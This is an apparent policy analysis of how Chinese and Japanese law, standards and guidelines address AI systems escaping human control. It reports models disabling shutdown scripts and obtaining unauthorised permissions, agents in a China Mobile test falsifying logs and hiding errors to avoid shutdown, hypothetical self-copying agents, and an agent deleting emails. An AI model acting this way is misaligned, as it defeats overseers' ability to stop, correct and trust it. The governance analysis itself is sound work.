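In a television interview, published in full as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen said that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can measure companies against it and companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers. Wen is an academic and doesn't speak for the regulator, but the prediction is plausible because officials already use recommended standards when they review filings under the Interim Measures.

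Courts might use the framework too. Under the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion, judges are to consider what a company did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. A victim's lawyer could point out that the framework, an official document, had recommended circuit breakers a year before the accident. Courts would not have to accept that argument, but it would put a company without circuit breakers in a difficult position.

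### How its ideas become standards

The framework's guidance usually turns into firmer requirements through technical standards. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI guidance of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster. TC260 published a draft plan of the necessary standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by that October. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk.

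In August 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, said in an interview that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, summarised the interview in an early issue. A month later, version 1.0 of the framework called for emergency measures in key sectors. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published practice guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents.

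A later issue of AI Safety in China describes the guidelines as a framework for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. They don't explicitly address frontier risks, the dangers from the most capable models. An operator that lost control of such a model would have to fit the incident into a framework designed mainly for other problems.

Grading these incidents may not be easy, because the seriousness of a loss of control can change quickly. Suppose one agent is deleting a user's emails and another is copying itself to computers outside the company. In the first few minutes, neither has done much damage, so a grade based on damage so far would be low for both. It would be more sensible to grade such incidents by whether the operator can still stop the system and whether the problem is spreading. TC260 has a reason to revise the guidelines along these lines, because Version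 3.0 includes emergency response in the principle on preventing loss of control.

Standards for agents are developing in the same way. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report that proposes eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. The report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also suggests limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms". A standard on intervention could make the circuit breaker a testable requirement, for instance by setting a maximum number of seconds between the order to stop and the agent's last action.

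China would also need people to run those tests. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China still needs to set up regular professional tests for poisoned training data and hidden flaws in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. If a model concealed its abilities, even an honest company could report a misleading result, so self-assessment alone would be a weak guarantee.

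### What "control" means in Chinese policy

Chinese policy documents use "control" in several senses, so it is hard to measure official concern by counting the word. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS), found no established definition of loss of control (失控) for AI in the Chinese literature. In general use, the term can mean that a thing fails to work according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A factory robot that makes wrong movements is out of control in the first sense, but not in the second if its operator can still cut the power.

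"Controllable" (可控) is broader still. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that China's 2026 rules on agents promote "indigenous controllability", which means compatibility with domestic operating systems, chips and models. An agent could meet that aim and still ignore an order to stop. Similarly, Version 3.0's list of inherent risks mentions countries cutting off the supply of chips and software.

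Losing control of AI can also mean losing political control. In Sheehan and Singer's reading, the party fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. These two fears overlap but lead to different rules. For example, a chatbot that reliably gives approved answers satisfies censors even if nobody can interrupt it in the middle of a task.

These ambiguities weaken some of the evidence that outsiders rely on. In 2025, *AI Safety in China* cited the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an essay on national security as evidence of concern about loss of control, but the slogan fits the other readings equally well. The passage in version 3.0 about models that disable their shutdown scripts is much better evidence, because it can hardly refer to chips or censorship.

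### How seriously does Beijing take the risk?

One reason to think the Chinese government takes loss of control seriously is that its frameworks have become more specific each year. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0, and wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations. Xi Jinping also said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and version 3.0 uses almost the same words in its principle on loss of control.

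More specific documents have begun to mention the risk, including joint guidelines on AI agents that the CAC issued in May 2026, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI affairs, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. A general law could give the frameworks' advice legal force, but researching one does not commit the government to passing it.

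Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was aimed primarily at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, rather than at foreigners. Its official English translation and calls for international cooperation suggested a foreign audience. But the earlier version had already led to domestic standards, and TC260 released the new one at a domestic event, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different initiative.

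The argument is a little weaker for version 3.0, which came out less than two weeks before Xi visited Washington for talks that included AI. Xi has kept using the theme abroad, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported another appeal in November. But version 3.0 also has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents, which a text written only for diplomats would hardly need.

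Sceptics can point to China's binding AI rules. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that the main reason for these rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and that this is unlikely to change. They also judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice. Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. In 2024, Zhuang's examples of the AI misuse that the CAC wanted to prevent were leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025, before the rules on companions and agents, that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules and had kept its influence through the yearly frameworks instead.

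Beijing also rejects slowing frontier AI development as a response to the risk. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for an American think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, reports that the foreign ministry dismissed such a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive as "fearmongering". State media called it a "Cold War playbook". According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology.

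The foreign ministry's reaction shows that China does not want to slow down, but it does not show whether China thinks AI might escape control. A government can believe that AI could escape and still think that standards and emergency plans will be enough, or that a pause would mostly help its rivals. The enforcement record is stronger evidence. Officials have acted against thousands of AI products in a single campaign on abuses and illegal content, while the advice on circuit breakers is still voluntary.

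The evidence suggests that China's government regards loss of control as a real danger but has so far asked experts to prepare for it without requiring much of companies. The grading standard that TC260 began to organise in September 2025 could show whether this is changing. Its drafters will have to decide whether a highly capable model with no users yet belongs in the top grades, and the CAC will have to decide whether to make the standard mandatory.

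## What do China's 2026 guidelines on AI agents require?

China's CAC, industry ministry and economic planning agency issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The guidelines impose almost no direct duties on companies. They describe the controls officials want agents to have, and leave it to other laws, filing systems and technical standards to make those controls compulsory. The most important of these standards, which will cover emergency shutdown, is not due until about the end of 2027.

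### A policy document that mostly promotes agents

The guidelines are formally "implementation opinions" (实施意见), a type of policy document that Chinese ministries use to organise their work. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains no offences or fines. In the last section, the three bodies commit to coordinating their policies, developing indicators of progress and adjusting the work as it proceeds.

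Only ten of the guidelines' 38 numbered items are in the security section. Most of the others promote the technology or its use in fields from farming to the courts. The guidelines help carry out the State Council's "AI+" initiative. According to Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a bilingual version of the CAC's answers to reporters, that initiative aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027.

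The guidelines define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The definition sets no minimum for autonomy, training compute or number of users. It covers both Summer Yue's email agent and a warehouse robot that plans its own route.

The text seldom names who has to act. Item 2, for example, calls for tools to better detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. The Chinese sentence, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, has no subject, and it comes in a chapter on building up the technology, next to calls for better datasets and software components. It is therefore better read as a research goal than as a duty a company could breach, although The Straits Times reported it as a requirement on developers.

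### Who decides, and what happens when an agent misbehaves

Discovering, intervening, blocking and recovering form a sensible sequence. If an agent began deleting a company's files, monitoring software would detect the unusual activity, someone would pause the agent and cut off its access, and the company would restore the files from a backup. Recovery is needed because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done, as when stopping Yue's agent did not bring back her emails. However, "non-compliant" is narrower than "uncontrolled", because an agent may ignore its user without breaking any law or regulation.

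Item 6 addresses that problem by calling for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. The agent must not exceed its authorisation, and the user keeps the right to know about its autonomous decisions and the final say over them. Under Item 6, the deletions by Yue's agent would have been unauthorised.

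The item does not say which decisions belong in which category. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers by itself, and the guidelines leave this open. It is also unclear how a user can have the final say over a decision that the agent makes alone. The decision would not be autonomous if the user had to approve it first, so the final say must mean that the user can find out what the agent is doing, stop it and reverse the result. A user can reverse a change to a draft document or a calendar entry but not an email that has already reached a customer, so it would make sense to require approval for anything irreversible.

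Item 8 of the guidelines lists "loss of operational control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. In its answers to reporters, the CAC attributes risks such as unauthorised actions and loss of control of behaviour (行为失控) to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. Here the Chinese term clearly refers to what an agent does, not to censorship or domestic chips. The guidelines do not define the risk or set a deadline for reporting an agent that nobody can stop. They recommend research into security tests, permission management and behavioural controls. Item 7 adds built-in rules and verifiable records of the agent's actions, possibly using blockchain.

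The guidelines never mention shutting an agent down. A possible reason for this modest treatment, according to Geopolitechs, is that many Chinese experts think stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. In their view, people can restrain an agent with computing quotas, spending limits, access rules and a means of shutting it down. The argument is reasonable for a well-run company, but it assumes that the restraints hold. Framework 3.0, published four months later, describes models that obtained permissions without authorisation and disabled their own shutdown scripts.

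### Grading by field, not by autonomy

Item 11 of the guidelines proposes grading agents by field of use and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator would decide where companies may use agents, and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For low-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on companies' own assessments, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

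A product recall is the closest the guidelines come to an official power to withdraw an agent. Item 11 tells authorities to use recalls in accordance with existing laws and standards, so it creates no new power. A recall would do little about an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, as is also true of open-weight models.

Autonomy does not affect an agent's risk grade, which is odd because the guidelines attribute the risks to high autonomy. An office agent that can only draft letters and one that can send them, spend money and install software would both start in the low-risk group. The second agent's potential impact could move it to a higher group, but the guidelines do not explain how officials should measure impact. Framework 3.0 at least grades a system on its intelligence, as well as its field and scale of use.

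An industry guide from June 2026 grades AI assistants by how good their security is, not by how autonomous they are, although it calls its top three levels "autonomous", "collaborative" and "self-governing". According to *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026), a report on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, a level 1 product has only basic protection, and a level 5 product can withstand advanced, persistent attacks. The guide also calls for human review of high-risk operations, including every operation that involves money in financial services. The guide is partly a sales document, because Xinhua's website led the work with a government research institute, and the report recommends Xinhua's own news archive as a trusted source of knowledge for such assistants.

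### The report on agent safety and the standards that followed

TC260, the committee behind the safety frameworks, published its 90-page report on agent safety in spring 2026. The report sorts 11 threats by the agent ability they involve (perception, planning, memory or action), according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Unauthorised tool use, where an agent exceeds its permissions, and cascading failure, where an error spreads from one part of a system to others, are two of the problems the newsletter highlights that directly concern control. In a cascading failure, stopping the agent that made the error may not stop the error from spreading.

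The proposed standards include ones for security testing, connections between agents, collaboration among several agents, and the classification of agent applications. A general security framework is first on the priority list. None of these is specifically about permissions, logging or stopping agents, although a framework or a testing standard could cover all three.

At a TC260 meeting that began on 31 March, the CAC proposed a separate, mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists the standard's main subjects, including the use of system permissions and tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, log retention, the blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. Manufacturers, developers and operators would have to comply. Some participants objected that the definition of an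 agent is unclear, that the technology is immature and that early binding rules could hold back innovation.

The national standards agency approved the project anyway. Its notice of 27 June, 国家标准委 (2026), gives the drafters 18 months, the longest period for any of the 29 mandatory standards it lists, which also cover products such as woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting.

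Researchers at China Mobile and a Beijing university tested ten leading models as agents in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something harmful. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The standard should therefore require companies to store logs where agents can't edit them, just as agents must not be able to tamper with a shutdown mechanism.

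Several other documents deal with parts of the problem.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Eight guidance documents on connecting agents (GB/Z 185-2026) | Agents' identities, their use of tools, and tracing of their actions | Published 22 May 2026; voluntary |
| Practice guideline on deploying and using agents | Assessment, deployment, operation and decommissioning | Published 1 July 2026; voluntary |
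| Practice guide on interactions between agents and with tools | Identity checks and access control | Draft; consultation closed 12 August 2026 |
| Standard on data processing by agents | Checks on tool use and memory; verification by two people in some high-risk cases | Proposed in spring 2026 |
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Permissions, human intervention, logs and emergency shutdown | Project approved 27 June 2026; will be mandatory |

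Han Kun lists the documents on connecting agents as technical guidance, although Zhu Yanran (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地*, calls them China's first national set of standards in the field. The documents give each agent an identity code and credentials. If an agent entered another company's system under its real identity, investigators could use these to find out whose agent it was. The draft on interactions also only recommends safeguards, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).

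SESEC explains that under the proposed data standard, the security requirements for a piece of data would also apply to any summary of it, including one in the agent's memory. A similar rule for users' instructions would be useful because it would require developers to preserve the limits on an agent in every summary, and Yue's limits were lost in one.

### An agent that manages a company's servers

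Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its rented cloud servers. The agent monitors traffic, starts new servers when demand rises and deletes those that seem unneeded. Then it mistakes the customer database for an unused copy.

The guidelines make developers responsible for building in rules and permission limits, and tools to detect, block and reverse bad behaviour. For example, an agent might be able to mark a server for deletion but need a person's approval to delete it. Cui Shuang's *智能体进入“联网时代”？* reports that Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president of the technology company Tencent, described similar practices at a November 2026 conference. Zhu said that people can monitor, interrupt and stop the agents, a system automatically blocks high-risk operations, and backups protect against accidental loss.

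The company that deploys the agent has to decide how much to trust it. TC260's practice guideline covers deployment, and 私隱專員公署 (2026), Hong Kong's privacy regulator, based a checklist on it. An organisation should understand the agent before using it, choose one with built-in protections and reject any with obviously unreasonable security risks. It should also check for recent news about the project, get the installation files from an official source and confirm that nobody has altered them. For the server agent, it would also be sensible to use a separate account with few permissions and keep backups that the agent can't reach.

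The user is the engineer who gives the agent its tasks. Under item 6, the engineer should know what the agent is doing and be able to overrule it. But the guidelines do not distinguish the engineer from the employer. If the company lets the agent delete servers automatically and the engineer objects, it is unclear which of them counts as the user and has the final say.

The company's business also affects the grade. An agent that runs a bakery's website would probably count as low-risk, while the same agent at a hospital or a power company could face filing, testing and recall. This is reasonable for direct damage, but a runaway agent could also use the bakery's servers to attack other companies. That danger depends on the agent's abilities and internet access, not on the company's business.

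### What authorities can enforce today

No authority can fine a company simply for ignoring the May guidelines, but other laws can apply to the same failure. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* notes that the July guideline is meant to help organisations use agents in line with China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If the server agent exposed customers' records, regulators could act under those laws, and the company's failure to limit the agent's permissions would count against it. If the agent deleted only the company's own test data after an engineer told it to stop, regulators would probably have nothing to enforce.

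Courts can award damages after harm, and might treat the guidelines as evidence of reasonable precautions. The filing system under the Interim Measures already covers some agents that offer generated content to the public, but its tests focus on content. The system may soon cover agents more fully. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a Legal Daily column of 4 December, Zhao Jingwu (2026) reports that a new national plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and companion services. Zhao warns that an out-of-control agent can search for vulnerabilities continuously, while defenders still depend on people. This is a good reason to test such agents before release, but the plan has not yet produced a filing rule that requires it.

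Government purchasing could work sooner, because a public body can require a stop mechanism and tamper-proof logs in its contracts. The CAC's existing guide for government bodies does not set these conditions. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application* points out that the guide does not specify how to choose AI models. The guide urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as those above them, so the effects of a strict or careless contract at the top could spread widely.

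The May guidelines encouraged self-regulation pacts. On 4 November 2026, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 17 other organisations launched one on agents. Cui reports that it calls for risk assessment, monitoring, circuit breakers for abnormal behaviour and joint handling of risks, including loss of control. How well such a pact works depends on how willing its members are to criticise each other.

The mandatory standard would have the greatest effect, because companies would have to meet it. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), another report on Xinhua's website, says the standard is expected to provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. The report describes the standard's scope as agent products and services for the public. It would therefore probably not cover an agent that a company built to run its own servers, or a new model that a developer was still testing internally.

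## What can Japan's government do about an uncontrolled AI system under the AI Promotion Act?

Under the AI Promotion Act, Japan's government can study an uncontrolled AI system, ask the company behind it for help and advise the company to switch it off, but it cannot order a shutdown. The Act has no fines, licences or deadlines for reporting an incident. Japan relies instead on cooperation, guidelines and laws written for other purposes. By contrast, South Korea's science minister can issue an order after a breach, and Chinese officials are drafting a mandatory standard on emergency shutdown.

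Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), the government's English version of the Act, has 28 articles, and nearly all of them set out what the state should do. In *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI rules, One Asia Lawyers find that only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies. The Act's principles state that AI developed or used for an improper purpose, or by an inappropriate method, could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, but they do not mention a system that its own operators cannot stop.

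### A duty to cooperate

Under Article 7, businesses that develop or provide AI products and services, or use AI in their work, should try to become more efficient through AI and to create new industries. They must also cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act.

This is a wide group. A bank that screens loan applicants with its own model would clearly be covered in Japan as a business that uses AI, though it might fall outside the Korean Act. A hospital or railway that uses AI would also be covered in Japan. A developer testing an unreleased model is probably covered too, because Article 7 includes those who intend to develop an AI product. Universities and other research bodies come under Article 6, under which they are only expected to try to cooperate.

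Article 7 does not specify what cooperation involves. Suppose a developer in Tokyo finds that an agent has copied itself to rented servers outside the company. Officials might ask for the agent's logs, access to the model and a list of the servers. They could argue that they need these to study the case, which is one of their tasks under the Act. The company could reply that the logs contain trade secrets and that a general duty to cooperate does not oblige it to hand over particular documents. Refusal carries no penalty, so a court may never have to decide who is right.

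The duty is even weaker for foreign companies. Unlike the Korean law, the Act does not require them to appoint a local representative, so officials may have no one in Japan to contact.

### What evidence does Article 16 require?

Article 16 is the part of the Act that officials would use after an incident. It gives the state three kinds of work:

- collecting information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad;
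- analysing cases in which AI, developed or used for an improper purpose or by an inappropriate method, has infringed people's rights or interests, and considering what to do about them;
- carrying out other research that helps to promote AI.

On the basis of the results, the state gives guidance, advice and information to research bodies, companies and others, and takes "other necessary measures".

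The case analysis applies only when an improper purpose or inappropriate method has already harmed someone's rights or interests. If the runaway agent deleted a stranger's files, it would clearly have harmed the stranger's interests, but whether the developer's method was inappropriate is harder to say. Running an agent with no spending limit and no isolation might qualify, while a careful developer whose precautions failed could argue that it did nothing improper. A model that switched off the monitoring in its own laboratory would not meet the test, because it infringed nobody's rights.

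Article 16 lets the government collect information even when no one has been harmed or is at fault. Officials can study a near miss, a worrying test result or an AI system's escape in another country, and give advice based on what they learn. They can therefore act earlier than they could under the Korean draft notice on incidents or China's Interim Measures. But they can act only on what they know, and companies don't have to report anything to them. The table covers the stages of an incident from discovery to prevention.

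| What officials want to do | What the Act gives them |
|---|---|
| Learn that a company has lost control of a system | Power to collect information, but no reporting duty on the company |
| Obtain logs and technical records | A general duty on the company to cooperate, with no penalty for refusal |
| Test the model | The company's consent |
| Have the system switched off | Guidance and advice |
| Respond if the company refuses | More guidance, and possibly publicity |
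| Prevent a repeat | New guidelines, advice to other companies and a review of the law |

#### Can the government name a company?

Only some summaries of the Act list publicly naming offending companies as one of the government's powers. Article 16 doesn't mention this power. The idea comes from official explanations of the law, which treat naming companies in serious cases as a form of providing information or as one of the "other necessary measures".

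Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, guidance from officials depends on voluntary cooperation, and they may not treat anyone unfavourably for declining to follow it. If the government published a company's name to warn the public about a dangerous system, it would have a good argument that it was only providing information. If it did so to punish the company for ignoring guidance, the company could object that this was a sanction without a basis in the statute. The threat of being named may still work on large companies, since few want to test the question in court. It would work less well on a small foreign developer with no reputation in Japan to protect.

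### The guidelines under Article 13

Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and which includes every cabinet minister, adopted them on 19 December 2025. The appropriateness guidelines, as they are usually called, encourage everyone involved in developing or using AI to act voluntarily and on their own initiative. They have a statutory basis but are not binding.

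The *AI事業者ガイドライン* (AI Guidelines for Business) give companies more detail. The internal affairs and economy ministries first published them in April 2024, and version 1.2 dates from 31 March 2026. The ministries describe them as non-binding soft law, an approach they say they chose mainly because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation. They warn that companies may lose business if society judges their efforts inadequate. One Asia Lawyers advise against reading the lack of hard law as permission to do nothing, because the two sets of guidelines fill the gaps in the Act and shape what people expect of a company in practice.

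The Guidelines for Business divide companies into developers, providers and business users, and set out what each should do. Developers should design for both expected and unexpected conditions. Providers, which build the AI into a product or service, should keep to the range of uses the developer set. Business users should check that the system is working to its specification. A hospital therefore has tasks of its own in Japan, whereas the Korean guidelines may count it only as a user whom others must protect. The Japanese guidelines are not directed at people who use AI outside business, but they describe what companies should do for them.

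#### Agents and robots

Version 1.2 defines an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. A footnote adds that "autonomously" includes systems with only some autonomy. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out for itself how best to reach a goal and then acts on the physical world, for example by moving or handling objects. Self-driving cars and warehouse robots that choose their own routes are both physical AI.

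The most relevant passage is in the safety principle, which applies to every company. It asks companies to ensure that people can control the AI, with regular and objective monitoring where necessary. The degree of control needed depends on how serious and how likely an infringement of rights could be, including one caused by unintended AI behaviour. Companies should also plan how they would respond if a system became unsafe, and be ready to act quickly.

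This covers loss of control reasonably well as a general aim. It includes unintended behaviour, calls for preparation, and applies before any damage occurs. But it sets no measure that an inspector could check, such as how long a stop may take or whether the AI can interfere with it. Under the principle on security, companies should prevent tampering that changes a system's behaviour or makes it stop unintentionally. That is sensible, but the principle doesn't cover stopping a system deliberately.

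The guidelines are more specific about robots, asking developers and providers to consider technical guardrails against risks such as linked robots becoming uncontrollable. TC260 similarly warns about robots in warehouses and fleets.

Under the guidelines, companies should consider having a person step in at suitable points and should guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. A footnote suggests reducing this bias by having people think of their own reasons for approving an AI's proposal before they approve it. This would counter approval fatigue, but it takes time, so a company following this advice would have to send people fewer decisions and limit what the agent can do without them.

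The expectations for record-keeping are firmer. Companies should, as far as is reasonable, log how a system was developed, its inputs and outputs, and how it reached its decisions. They should consider accident investigations and damages claims when deciding how long to keep the logs. Such logs might be the developer's only way to find out where the runaway agent's copies went.

#### What the appendix adds

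The main text explains what companies should aim for and leaves methods to a long appendix. The ministries present the appendix's examples as a reference from which each business can choose, so even a detailed recommendation there about an agent's permissions would have less weight than the principles.

The appendix does describe how an agent acting on its own might order goods or delete files without anyone intending it, as happened to Summer Yue's inbox. Oddly, it lists this under false output, next to chatbots that invent facts. An agent that has lost an instruction isn't mistaken about a fact, so checking its answers for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

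One footnote says that agentic AI, in which several agents work together, may connect to other AI systems over the internet and become uncontrollable (制御不能). Another says that as agents become more autonomous, human monitoring alone may well be too slow for interactions between AI systems, and suggests looking into new methods, such as having AI systems monitor each other.

The second footnote contains a frank admission of a weakness in the main text's approach, which relies heavily on people watching agents and stepping in. Monitoring by other AI could match the agents' speed, but it would create a new weakness if the monitor had the same blind spots as the agents or could communicate with them. A fixed limit on what an agent can access avoids both problems.

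A manager who reads only the ministries' summary of the appendix would miss these warnings. The summary's table of 21 example risks, which range from poisoned training data to energy use, does not include loss of control. The ministries note that the table is incomplete, so the omission does not mean that they dismiss the risk.

### The Hiroshima code

Japan's Guidelines for Business refer developers of the most advanced AI systems to an international code of conduct, which the guidelines reproduce. G7 leaders issued the code in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that May as G7 chair.

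Its first action is about testing. Developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as an attacker would. They should test in a secure environment and at several points in the life cycle, especially before release. The code then lists risks that deserve attention. They include:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
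- the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems;
- control of physical equipment and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- chain reactions that could seriously harm a whole city or community.

Self-replication is the clearest loss-of-control risk on the list. A developer could test for it by giving a model access to a closed network and watching whether it tries to move its own files to another machine. The code doesn't specify a test, though, or a result that would require a developer to hold a model back. Under the code, developers should take suitable measures against the risks they find so that their systems don't pose unreasonable risks, but they decide what is reasonable.

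Other actions apply after release. Developers should watch for incidents and new risks, keep records of reported incidents, and share information about dangerous capabilities, including unintended ones, with other organisations and, where appropriate, public authorities. If developers did this promptly, it would make up for much of what the Act lacks.

Version 1.2 weakened the link between the code and Japanese companies. The previous version said that developers of advanced AI should comply with the code, while the new one says only that it is desirable for them to refer to it. Neither wording is binding, but a customer or a judge could more easily hold a company to the old one.

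#### How the reporting works

The G7 agreed on a reporting framework in December 2024, and the OECD has run it since February 2025. A developer checks its own practices against the code and answers a set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. Companies that provide AI built by others can answer most of the questions too. 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese, had published reports by March 2026.

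Taking part is voluntary. Participants mostly mention internal benefits, such as better cooperation between teams and a clearer view of where the company spends its effort on risk. Outsiders can also compare what companies say about testing and ask about gaps. However, a report is the company's own account of its practices, and it does not serve as an emergency alert, because a developer that had just lost control of a model would have no reason to fill in the questionnaire.

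### The Second Basic Plan

Article 18 of the Act requires the government to adopt a Basic Plan for AI. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025, aiming to restore Japan's strength through "Trustworthy AI". It replaced that plan less than seven months later. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, explains that the spread of AI agents had changed the situation considerably.

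The plan mainly aims to increase the use of AI. Its goals include making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and putting agents into fields from shipbuilding to policing. It describes "AI creating AI" as having become possible now that AI writes software in practice, but lists this among AI's new abilities rather than its dangers. TC260 and the Hiroshima code, by contrast, treat similar developments as risks.

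The plan's English translation never uses the phrase "loss of control", but its governance section describes related risks. It says that agents have made AI's risks considerably more complex and serious. Its examples include unclear responsibility, cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously, and large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions. All of these can follow when people lose control of a system, but the section doesn't mention operators trying to stop a system and failing.

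As in China, the vocabulary can mislead. The autonomy praised in the plan is often Japan's independence from foreign technology. The promised support for "AI control functions" appears in an item about disinformation, next to tools for recognising AI-generated content.

#### Control functions built into design

To address these risks, the government will keep revising laws and guidelines, ask organisations to make clear who is responsible for their AI, and promote technical standards that build control functions into the design of AI models. It also wants evaluations based on those standards.

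The technical part of the plan is the most promising for dealing with loss of control, because a way to interrupt an agent is usually harder to add after the agent is built. But the plan doesn't define "control function", which could mean an emergency stop that the model can't interfere with or just a filter that blocks offensive answers. A standard for such emergency stops would fill the largest gap in the Guidelines for Business.

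Much of this work would fall to the Japan AI Safety Institute, which already publishes a guide to evaluating AI. Under the plan, the institute is to get more technical staff and better facilities. Its tasks would include evaluating frontier models that could threaten national security, collecting information on incidents abroad and sharing information in a crisis. The plan also says that ministries should use the results in their rules and operations, but it does not say that a bad result would stop a release.

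The plan leaves open what role people should play once agents do most of the work. A footnote describes three options under discussion. A human "in the loop" takes part directly in the AI's task, a human "on the loop" designs and monitors the process while the AI does the work, and a human "in the lead" controls AI as a tool and keeps the initiative. On-the-loop monitoring suits fast agents, but the appendix to the Guidelines for Business predicts that it will fail when AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow.

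#### Foreign developers

Many of the most capable AI models come from abroad, so Japan's government needs help from companies it cannot easily command. The plan calls for more cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers, but does so in an item on cyber defence. The aim is to find and repair weaknesses in important systems, partly by using frontier models, before attackers exploit them. The safety institute is also to gather information on how well AI models do this work.

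This could indirectly help with loss of control. A developer that already talks to Japanese officials about its model's hacking ability is more likely to call them if the model gets into a Japanese company's network. But the plan includes no request for developers to provide early access to new models or report an escape, though it would have been a natural place for one.

### Is cooperation enough?

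Speed is a strong argument for Japan's approach. The ministries revised the Guidelines for Business in March 2025 and again in March 2026, and the cabinet rewrote the Basic Plan in less than seven months. South Korea's notice on incident reporting, under a December 2024 statute, was still a draft in August 2026. A rule about agents protects nobody if companies have moved on to something else by the time it is issued. The government can also correct soft law quickly when it turns out to be wrong.

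Defenders of the Act can also argue that companies speak more freely to an adviser than to a prosecutor. An engineer who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities risks little by telling the safety institute, but under a law with fines, the company's lawyers might want to wait until they were certain. This argument has some merit because early, uncertain reports are the most useful. But Japan has not yet made such reports routine. According to the appendix, companies may regard their near misses as intellectual property, which makes it hard to gather reports of them for everyone's benefit.

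Other Japanese laws also apply to AI. The Guidelines for Business state that companies must obey existing law on personal data, intellectual property and particular industries. Transport rules, for example, apply to a self-driving car. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law makes it easier to use personal data for AI development, but also introduces penalties for companies that break the conditions. If an AI agent attacked computer networks, the government could turn to cyber-defence legislation from 2025, which provides for the police and the Self-Defense Forces to disable servers used in serious attacks. That is much closer to a power to halt an AI system than anything in the AI Promotion Act.

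These laws have gaps that matter for autonomous systems. Criminal law generally punishes people who act intentionally, but if an AI agent breaks into a server on its own initiative, no person may have intended it. Industry rules apply to particular products, so a general-purpose model in a laboratory may fall outside all of them. In the Cabinet Office plan, the government promises to keep examining who should be responsible when agents cause damage.

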